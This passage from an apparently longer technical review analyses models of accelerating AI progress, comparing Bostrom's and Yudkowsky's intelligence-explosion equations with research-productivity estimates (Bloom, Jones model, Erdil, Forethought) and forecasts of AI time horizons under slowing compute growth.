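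This is a good argument against a sudden jump. But Kurzweil's answer doesn't need one if difficulty had been rising in proportion to speed all along. Yudkowsky has a reply to that as well: a regular curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would falsely imply that human engineers could make only slower-than-exponential progress. With constant input $R$ and difficulty proportional to $S$, the relation gives

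$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto \frac{R}{S} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \frac{dS}{dt} = \text{constant}$$

Speed did not rise in a straight line, but that rules out a steep difficulty curve only if research input was constant. If the industry had doubled its research input every 18 months, the same steep curve would have produced Moore's law, and the trend over calendar time could continue under AI without any coincidence.

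The argument therefore depends on how fast input grew. Yudkowsky's own evidence includes Intel's exponentially growing investment of researcher-hours and money in successive generations of processors. He adds that computing power doubled faster than the investment did, and relays the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If spending and staff are a fair measure of input, $b$ is between 0 and 1. Progress would then speed up once the researchers ran on their own chips, as he expected, but less than in the 26-month calculation.

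### The computers that engineers already used

Spending and staff may be too narrow a measure. Chip designers have long worked with computers, and each generation of chips gave them better ones. A critic can therefore object that the fitted trend already includes the feedback from chips to chip research, and that there's no reason to expect a break when AI makes that feedback more complete. The largest processor in one Intel line had over two billion transistors by 2013, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that engineering at that scale requires computer assistance.

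The same relation shows how far this objection goes. Suppose $N$ engineers each become more productive as computers speed up, in proportion to $S^a$. Then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N S^a}{D(S)}$$

If $N$ is constant and growth is exponential, difficulty must have been rising as $S^a$. Better tools hid part of this rise. When AI takes over and the whole process runs $S$ times as fast, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{1-a}$. For example, if each doubling of computer speed made engineers 20% more productive, $a$ is about 0.26, and speed becomes infinite after 35 months instead of 26. In this model, the existing feedback delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

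With a constant staff, $a$ would have to be 1 to rule out any speed-up. Research would then already have been going as fast as the computers allowed, and engineers who thought twice as fast would have added nothing, which is hard to believe of an industry that kept hiring engineers. But the staff was growing, and the two effects add, so difficulty grows as $S^{a+b}$ with rising research input. If input doubled every three years, and each doubling of computer speed made researchers 41% more productive, then $a$ and $b$ are both one half and the calendar trend simply continues. Kurzweil's answer looks much less arbitrary on these numbers than it does if we assume that engineers had constant tools and budgets. The numbers are only an example, though, and $a$ is harder to measure than spending on staff.

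### Rising effort and the meaning of intelligence

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that history contradicts both suppositions in Bostrom's model. To show that effort was not constant, he cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that intelligence did not double along with hardware.

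He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch no matter who is fishing, so AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as people, although he grants they might cope better with the growing stock of knowledge. This agrees with the models above, in which difficulty depends on the level reached and not on who does the work.

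Thorstad concludes from the rise in effort that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing. The effort per doubling did increase, but recalcitrance, as both Bostrom and Thorstad define it, is the effort per unit of added capacity, which fell. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about 3 million-fold, and so did the number of units added each year. Effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 160,000.

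The correction therefore changes Bostrom's result less than it first appears to. An eighteen-fold rise in effort over 21.5 doublings gives $b \approx 0.19$, so recalcitrance falls as $I^{-0.81}$ instead of $I^{-1}$. With his other assumptions unchanged, intelligence becomes infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

The objection about intelligence is stronger. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone wants to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

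Suppose, then, that intelligence is the logarithm of hardware capacity, $H$, while each doubling of hardware still takes the same effort. Every unit of intelligence now takes the same effort too, so recalcitrance is constant. If the AI does all the research with effort proportional to its intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially and hardware follows

$$\frac{dH}{dt} \propto H \log H$$

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* analyses this equation. Its solution grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. Thorstad makes the stronger claim that, on the corrected assumptions, the model would not give even exponential growth in intelligence. He is right if both changes are made together, so that intelligence is logarithmic and the effort per doubling of hardware keeps rising exponentially with each doubling, but neither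 change is enough alone.

The logarithm may not be the right scale. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo rating, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an Elo rating is itself the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which a player twice as strong as an opponent has odds of two to one. The same programs improved exponentially on that measure, so their linear gains are partly a result of the rating scale.

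Bostrom's equation limits the choice of scale for intelligence because it sets the system's research effort equal to $I$, so $I$ must double when the amount of research the system can do doubles. Computing speed comes close, since a researcher on a chip twice as fast gets through twice as much thinking in a month. A chess rating or a test score has no such link to research. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recent models often avoid the problem by tracking computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips supports. These models describe a growing workforce of AI researchers but leave out any growth in how clever each one is.

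The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's paper, has defended Bostrom against a similar complaint from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that Bostrom's case never depended on intelligence being a single number, and that the equations are a toy model for expressing qualitative possibilities. MIRI adds that any overall score for the chess computer Deep Blue or for Google Maps would hide important strengths and gaps. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that feedback speeds things up, but it doesn't support the figures of 7.5 and 18 months, which depend on a precise scale for intelligence and a precise difficulty curve.

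## Estimating how fast improvement gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure a difficulty curve and the source of the eighteen-fold rise in effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom. It compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms, with Moore's law as the leading example, and finds that chips had become much harder to improve. Its figures also imply that chip progress would speed up if research effort grew as fast as the chips improved.

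### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by the effective number of researchers to get research productivity, the inverse of difficulty. For chips, the growth rate is the easier of the two to estimate. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding.

The number of researchers is harder to find. Research spending can rise just because wages do, so Bloom and colleagues measured research input by dividing spending by an estimate of researchers' wages. If spending grows 10% a year and wages grow 4%, research input grows about 6%. Skilled wages tend to rise faster than consumer prices, so dividing by consumer prices instead would usually make research input appear to grow faster and research productivity appear to fall further.

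On this measure, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The growth rate hardly changed, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The whole estimated decline therefore comes from the count of researchers, and any error in that count leads to an error in the estimate.

Most criticism is about this count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure returns to research, list several things that can go wrong with it:

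- A narrow count, such as the people working on leading products, can grow far faster than a broad count of everyone in the field, because it starts from a lower base.
- Better instruments and discoveries in neighbouring fields also cause progress, and a count of researchers misses them.
- The last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, in which case the count overstates the growth of research input.

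They also relay an earlier criticism that reasonable changes to how inputs are measured alter the findings, especially for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues knew about the problem. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they could not assemble a record of the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They studied only cases for which they could find data they trusted, and these may not be typical.

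Erdil and colleagues also tested whether Bloom's data for the whole US economy show that research input affects productivity at all. They could not rule out an effect of zero (p = 0.13). Input and productivity had risen together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating their effects. The same difficulty arises with time and cumulative production in Sahal's algebra. They think a similar criticism applies to Bloom's other cases, although they did not run the test on chips. Chips presumably would not have improved without researchers, but the evidence for this link seems to come mostly from what we know about how chips are designed, and only weakly from the statistics.

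Another complaint is about how to measure "harder". Bloom and colleagues measure the effort needed for a given *percentage* improvement, which is the right choice for asking whether exponential growth can continue. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the research, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. The effort needed to add each transistor, which corresponds to Bostrom's recalcitrance, fell, however.

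### The Jones model

To turn the eighteen-fold figure into a forecast, we need a formula for how progress depends on research input and on the level already reached. The standard one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 and later worked with Bloom on the chip data. If $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is research input, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{1-\beta} L^{\lambda}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

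where $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly improvement gets harder: with the same research input, each doubling of $A$ divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is zero, difficulty never rises.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the rate of progress rises when more people work at the same time. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling it raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

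Suppose that research input and technology both grow at steady rates, $g_L$ and $g_A$. The left side of the second equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The fall in $A^{-\beta}$ has to cancel the rise in $L^{\lambda}$ exactly:

$$\lambda g_L = \beta g_A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

The ratio $r$ is the *returns parameter*. It tells us how many times the technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. An eighteen-fold rise over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 is 6.7% a year, so for chips

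$$r = \frac{0.35}{0.067} \approx 5.2$$

This is the inverse of the exponent $b \approx 0.19$ that the same rise in effort gave in the correction to Bostrom's model.

Other estimates for hardware are similar. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites Tom Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, but says they may be somewhat too high.

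### One record, two readings

For $r = 5.2$, the industry has to increase its research input by 14% with each doubling of chip density to keep growth steady. Now suppose that AI does the research and that its research input rises in proportion to $A$. Each doubling of density then increases input by 100%, when 14% would have been enough, so progress speeds up. Putting $L \propto A$ into the Jones model gives the general rule:

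$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently if $r > 1$. If $r = 1$, growth stays exponential, and if $r < 1$, it slows. So the data that show chips getting harder to improve also imply acceleration, provided research input keeps pace with the chips.

Thorstad reads the same record as a reason for doubt. He says the rise in effort behind Moore's law cannot go on, and that even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. He also gives examples from other fields. Companies developed more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

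The compounding argument is incomplete because research input compounds too. A decline in research productivity slows progress only if input grows more slowly than difficulty. Over the 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014, a 14% rise in difficulty per doubling compounds to a factor of 18, while an input that doubled each time would grow 3 million-fold.

Thorstad's conclusion could still be right if research input can't keep up or if difficulty starts rising much faster. He has reasons for expecting both. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, one slow step can hold back an entire process, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. But these arguments about the future are separate from the eighteen-fold figure.

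The case for acceleration also needs extra assumptions. Research input has to rise in proportion to $A$, which here measures transistors per chip. But a denser design doesn't add AI researchers until factories have made the chips and someone has installed them. Some research spending also goes to equipment, which additional AI researchers may not be able to replace. And $\beta$ has to stay low at densities that no one has reached. An $r$ of 5 leaves a wide margin for error in the historical estimate, but that margin doesn't cover a change in the difficulty curve.

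In Bloom's figures for the US economy, productivity grew 1.4% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew 5.2%, so $r$ is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate, which sets $\lambda$ at 1, is 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity requires more than eight times as much research input as the last, so merely doubling the input would be far too little. Ideas are getting harder to find both in chips and in the wider economy, but if research input doubled with each doubling of productivity, chip progress would accelerate and US productivity growth would slow, because their values of $r$ differ.

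### Why the same r can give different dates

The value of $r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast. Let $g$ be the growth rate when research input starts rising in proportion to $A$, and measure $A$ relative to its level at that moment. The Jones model then has the solution

$$A(t) = \big[1 - (\lambda - \beta)\,g\,t\,\big]^{-1/(\lambda-\beta)}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the bracket reaches zero, and $A$ becomes infinite, at

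$$t^* = \frac{1}{(\lambda - \beta)\,g}$$

The date when the model reaches infinity depends on the *difference* between the two exponents, but steady growth reveals only their ratio, $r$. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, then $r = 5$, and with an initial growth rate of 35% a year the model reaches infinity after 3.6 years. Halving both exponents leaves $r$ at 5 but doubles the time to 7.1 years. After three years, $A$ has grown 9.9-fold in the first case and 3.9-fold in the second.

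| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 18 months | 10 | 6 | Infinite after 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 21 months | 16 | 12 | Infinite after 7.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 months | 24 | 24 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 25 months | 27 | 30 | Slows |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 26 months | 31 | 37 | Slows |

With $r = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$, progress slows gradually. $A$ grows 12-fold in ten years, compared with 33-fold if growth had stayed at 35%.

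A slowing process can also be very fast at first. Forethought works through a case in which $r = 0.7$ and AI software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. The initial growth rate therefore matters as much as whether $r$ is above 1 when the concern is rapid change in the first year.

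To separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$, researchers need periods when input and technology did not grow in step. Without such data, they often assume a value for one exponent and calculate the other. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes $r = 1.25$ for software from Erdil and colleagues, sets $\lambda$ at 0.4, and obtains $\beta = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32$. With these values and GATE's initial software growth rate of 70% a year, the formula above gives a time to infinity of 18 years, compared with 7 years if $\lambda = 1$ and $r$ is unchanged. The documentation is also inconsistent about the assumed value of $\lambda$, using 0.14 in the next calculation.

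### Estimates for software

Software matters more than chips for many forecasts because an AI company could improve its software without building new factories. Software progress usually means greater efficiency, with a program needing less computing to achieve the same result. Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for five kinds of software.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency, using a known relation between rating and computing speed. They measured research input by the daily number of tests completed on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform. They fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps.

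The estimates were $\lambda = 0.39$, $\beta = 0.48$ and $r = 0.83$, with a standard error of 0.15 on $r$. Testing and efficiency had not risen in lockstep, so in this case the data could separate the exponents. If research input rose in proportion to efficiency, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. But given the standard error, $r$ could easily be above 1.

Dividing Stockfish's average growth in efficiency, 55% a year, by the 23% growth in testing would have given $r = 2.4$, nearly three times the fitted value and on the other side of the threshold. This shortcut works well when growth is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. The figure of 5.2 for chips comes from the same shortcut. It is more reliable there because chip density grew much more steadily, but the Stockfish result is a reason not to treat 5.2 as accurate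 to the decimal place.

Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress for each of the other four fields. They measured input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range for $r$, from about 0.03 to 37, and used Bayesian statistics to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median r | 90% range | Shortcut estimate |
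|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (trials needed to learn a task) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below 1. Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and that estimate has the weakest data. Its doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. With one observation per field, the researchers also couldn't check whether the Jones model fitted. The ranges assume that the model and the input measure are right, so the real uncertainty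 is wider.

Forethought starts with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and reports that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, suggested a value at least as high for language models. For algorithms in general, it uses a median efficiency improvement of 28% a year on large problems and growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. These rates would make $r$ about 4, although Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

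It then adjusts the estimates upward. Combining better training methods with other gains, such as techniques that make a finished model run faster, might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Forethought's best guess is that $r$ is between 1 and 4.

Computing power was growing throughout this period, which let researchers run more and larger experiments, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. To allow for this, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a stage in which AI does the research on a fixed amount of hardware. Both the upward and the downward adjustments are judgments, and they are large enough to move $r$ across the threshold. The range is a fair summary of how little anyone knows, but we can't use it to determine whether progress would accelerate.

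Accounting for unmeasured computing could lower the shortcut estimate of $r$ for computer vision from 1.45 to roughly 0.9. The estimate of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If researchers and computing contributed equally to research input, and computing grew fourfold a year, total input would have grown about 2.7-fold a year, which gives the lower value of $r$. The equal weights and fourfold growth are only illustrative, but they are not extreme. The computation used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

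Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to count all the inputs. They combine the growth in human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that help with research, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most research for its money will spend on each input in proportion to its effect on total research effort.

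In practice, they don't know the shares. They take staff numbers and experimental computing as each roughly tripling every year, so any mixture of the two triples as well. They also use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. This gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

This does not show that $r$ is exactly at the threshold. The collected estimates of staff growth range from twofold to threefold a year. The efficiency estimate covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Estimates of efficiency gains for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year while staff triples, $r$ is 2.1. If staff only doubles, $r$ is 3.3.

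The calculation also requires steady growth, but research input has not grown steadily in recent times. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. They left this increase out because they assumed that such systems were still a small part of total research spending, and because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. A current estimate of $r$ would need current figures for both research input and algorithmic progress, which AI companies have mostly not published.

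They also treat the effect of better AI on research input as something to measure separately, instead of assuming that input rises in proportion to $A$. If a large improvement in AI adds only a little research input, progress can slow even when $r$ is above 1.

### Algorithms that help only at large scale

The software estimates all treat efficiency as one number that applies equally to small and large programs, but efficiency gains often depend on scale. For example, if one method of sorting a list takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ items and a better method takes about $n \log_2 n$, the better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. A researcher who compared the two methods on longer lists each year would measure rising efficiency even though neither method had changed.

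Something similar seems to happen with AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If research input triples every year, these rates correspond to an $r$ of 0.8 for the largest models and 0.4 for small ones. An estimate from the largest models would therefore be too optimistic for research on small ones, and an estimate from small models would be too pessimistic for research on the largest.

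The usual way of measuring algorithmic progress makes this easy to miss. Researchers often assume that an AI model's capability, $C$, depends on *effective compute*, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computation, $T$:

$$C = A \times T$$

They then work out $A$ from the progress that extra computation does not explain. In this formula, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of computation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

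$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Under the alternative formula, better algorithms ($A$) help only while there is enough computation ($T$) to use them. If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. If AI researchers then raise $A$ to 1,000 while $T$ stays at 100, capability rises to 100,000 under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the alternative. The two formulas give identical results until $A$ exceeds $T$, so a record from years of rapidly growing computation might not distinguish them.

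Cunningham and colleagues offer this only as an extreme case, and they give another explanation for Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies expected to need them. If computation had stopped growing, they might have looked for ways to get more from small training runs, as university groups with little computing power already do. The slow progress on small models would then be due as much to a lack of effort as to a lack of possible improvements.

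Gundlach's figures cannot separate these explanations, because they come from years when the largest training runs kept growing. In a better test, a growing research staff would have a fixed amount of computation for several years and a strong incentive to use it more efficiently. If efficiency kept rising at the old rate, an $r$ estimated from the years of growing computation would be a reasonable guide to a stage with fixed hardware.

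## Predicting a stage in which inputs grow more slowly

No leading AI company has held its computing power (compute) fixed for several years, so that case is untested. Companies are more likely to keep adding compute, but at a slower rate. METR's time horizon and the compute behind it both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

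### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation starts from the assumption that a model's time horizon, $h$, depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute $T$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$:

$$h = F(A\,T)$$

At this point $F$ can be any smooth function. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%, and write $g$ for growth rates. Then

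$$g_h = \gamma\,(g_T + g_A)$$

The researchers then use the Jones model to explain where better algorithms come from, with the compute that a company uses for experiments, $X$, as the only research input. If $X$ grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at $g_A = r\,g_X$, where $r$ is the returns parameter. They leave out human researchers because experiments may be the main bottleneck and because this simplifies the algebra.

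Finally, they assume that the company splits its total research compute, $K$, between training and experiments in fixed proportions. All three quantities then grow at the same rate, and

$$g_h = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_K$$

Horizon growth and compute growth were both roughly constant over the period, so $\gamma$ must have been constant too. That makes $F$ a power law: multiplying effective compute by ten always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If this continues,

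$$\text{future } g_h = \frac{\text{past } g_h}{\text{past } g_K} \times \text{future } g_K$$

A forecaster can use this formula without knowing $\gamma$ or $r$ separately. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and later spending estimates, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, so the ratio is close to 1.

But we can't infer from two straight trend lines that growth in compute caused growth in the horizon. Compute grew so steadily that a horizon depending only on the date would fit the same history. Sahal made the same point about production and time. The causal claim comes from the assumptions, and the researchers tested part of it.

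### Models that differ mainly in size

AI companies often release a family of models with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If $F$ is a power law, plotting log horizon against log compute within a family should give a straight line, and every family should have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R-squared of 0.906, but the points levelled off at the top.

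Part of the levelling may come from how Meta trained its models. It trained all three Llama sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, whereas a company using its compute efficiently would have given the larger models more. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error. R-squared rose to 0.949, and the slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8.

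They don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and some levelling remains. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether slower growth in experimental compute would slow the improvement of algorithms. That untested link accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown.

### Distant milestones slip furthest

If compute growth halves, a 7-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires about 6.4 doublings, which would take 89 months instead of 45.

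Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast has a later and sharper slowdown. They took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon arrives four years later than the simple trend suggests at 50% reliability (2033 instead of 2029), and seven years later at 80% reliability.

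The 80% milestone slips more because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with. It has further to climb when the slowdown starts, so more of its climb takes place at the slower rate. If the doubling time becomes $k$ times as long at date $s$, a milestone that was due at a later date $d$ is late by

$$(k - 1)(d - s)$$

The table applies this to a model with a two-hour horizon, a 7-month doubling time and growth that halves after 24 months. It assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is within the range METR found.

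| Milestone | Months away on the old trend | Extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% reliability | 30 | 6 |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% | 45 | 21 |
| Working month, 80% | 61 | 37 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% | 70 | 46 |

On the old trend, the 80% horizon reaches a length of one month about 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon does. For the slowdown in the published forecast to lengthen that gap by three years, the same formula implies that growth must fall to about 30% of its former rate.

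### How much depends on compute alone

Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model. They used earlier estimates for OpenAI, in which labour has about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and $r$ is 0.95. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour made little difference, despite its large weight, because they assumed that OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute.

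If staff instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same calculation would give a fall of about 35%. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate regardless of how fast compute grew, the fall would be about 26%.

| What determines algorithmic progress when compute growth halves | Horizon doubling time | From 2 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff; the old rate continues | 9.4 months | 60 months |
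| Compute and staff, with staff tripling each year | 10.7 | 68 |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold | 12.7 | 81 |
| Compute alone | 14 | 89 |

The middle rows assume that hiring continues at its old rate. If a shortage of money slows both hiring and compute growth, which Whitfill and colleagues consider plausible, the last row applies even to a company whose researchers matter a lot.

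The model also excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers find better algorithms at an increasing rate without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion is contestable and that their forecast would hold only until such an acceleration began.

#### The lag before algorithms slow down

The proportional rule also skips over a lag. When experimental compute starts growing more slowly, algorithmic progress doesn't drop to its new rate at once. In the Jones model, the doubling time of efficiency moves gradually towards its new value, and the remaining gap halves every

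$$\frac{\text{doubling time of experimental compute}}{\lambda}$$

Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because they put the half-life at a matter of months while compute is growing quickly. If compute doubles every 14 months after the slowdown, the half-life is 14 months with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value *GATE* uses, the half-life is almost three years, and the slowdown would take much longer to show up in full.

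In the extreme case, where compute stopped growing altogether, the rule would predict no further growth in the horizon, yet researchers could still run as many experiments as before. Suppose efficiency had been improving 3.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate (95% interval about 2-fold to 37-fold). After three years of frozen compute, the horizon would have doubled if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and nearly tripled if both are 0.4. The calendar trend would predict 35-fold growth over the same period, so the rule's prediction, though wrong, would be much closer.

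An actual cut in compute is harder to fit into the model $h = F(AT)$. Reducing $T$ tenfold would lower the horizon $h$, but a company that lost most of its chips would still have the models it had already trained. After a cut, $T$ can therefore only describe the next model the company trains from scratch.

#### Shifting compute from experiments to training

A company facing a slowdown could also stop splitting its compute in fixed proportions. Suppose it uses a tenth of its research compute for training, and the total now only doubles each year. It could still increase training compute fivefold a year for two years:

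| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Experiments | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 40 |

With $r = 0.95$, and ignoring the lag, effective compute doubles 5.3 times in those two years, compared with 3.9 times under fixed proportions. In the third year, training would need 125 units but the total would be only 80, so the company would have to stop shifting compute to training, and it would have given up two years of growth in experiments. A shift like this could hide a slowdown in compute from anyone watching the time horizon, and then make the bend in the time-horizon trend more abrupt.

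#### If the power law fails

The levelling-off among the larger models might also be real. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed $\gamma$ to fall as compute grows, the curve fitted the model families slightly better (R-squared 0.972), and the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Each doubling of the horizon then needs more compute than the last, while compute itself grows more slowly.

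This version is harder to reconcile with the historical trend. If $\gamma$ had been falling while compute grew steadily, horizon growth should have slowed unless algorithms were improving faster and faster. Instead, it has sped up, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 in METR's January 2026 estimates. The seven-year figure is most useful for showing how sensitive the forecast is, since a slight bend in a chart of 30 points adds five years.

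### Why compute growth might slow

Whitfill and colleagues inferred the slowdown from OpenAI's spending plans. In 2025, Epoch AI gave a more general reason to expect one, based on *lead time*, the delay between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

A company that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. At $3 billion, the company needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and at $10–30 billion it may need a power plant as well, which takes two to three. Around $300 billion, someone has to build a new chip factory, and the lead time reaches four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

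Epoch thinks investors will pay for one tenfold increase in compute at a time, rather than several at once, because the returns are so uncertain. They will see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next increase, and longer lead times make them wait longer for each decision. So the more compute a company has, the longer its next proportional increase takes, which gives the input its own difficulty curve.

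Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch expected lead times to delay it to about 2035. The direction of this delay is more convincing than its size. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so an extra year of lead time for each accounts for under two years of the delay. The rest presumably comes from delays that build up over successive rounds of investment. Epoch also gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says it might be only four.

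Companies can also shorten lead times. Elon Musk's xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Better evidence about what AI systems will earn might persuade investors to commit before the last product is on sale. Epoch considered these objections and still expected a slowdown.

The slowdown in input growth had not arrived by late 2026. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and Epoch AI later reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for 2026, nearly four times as much. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* put OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

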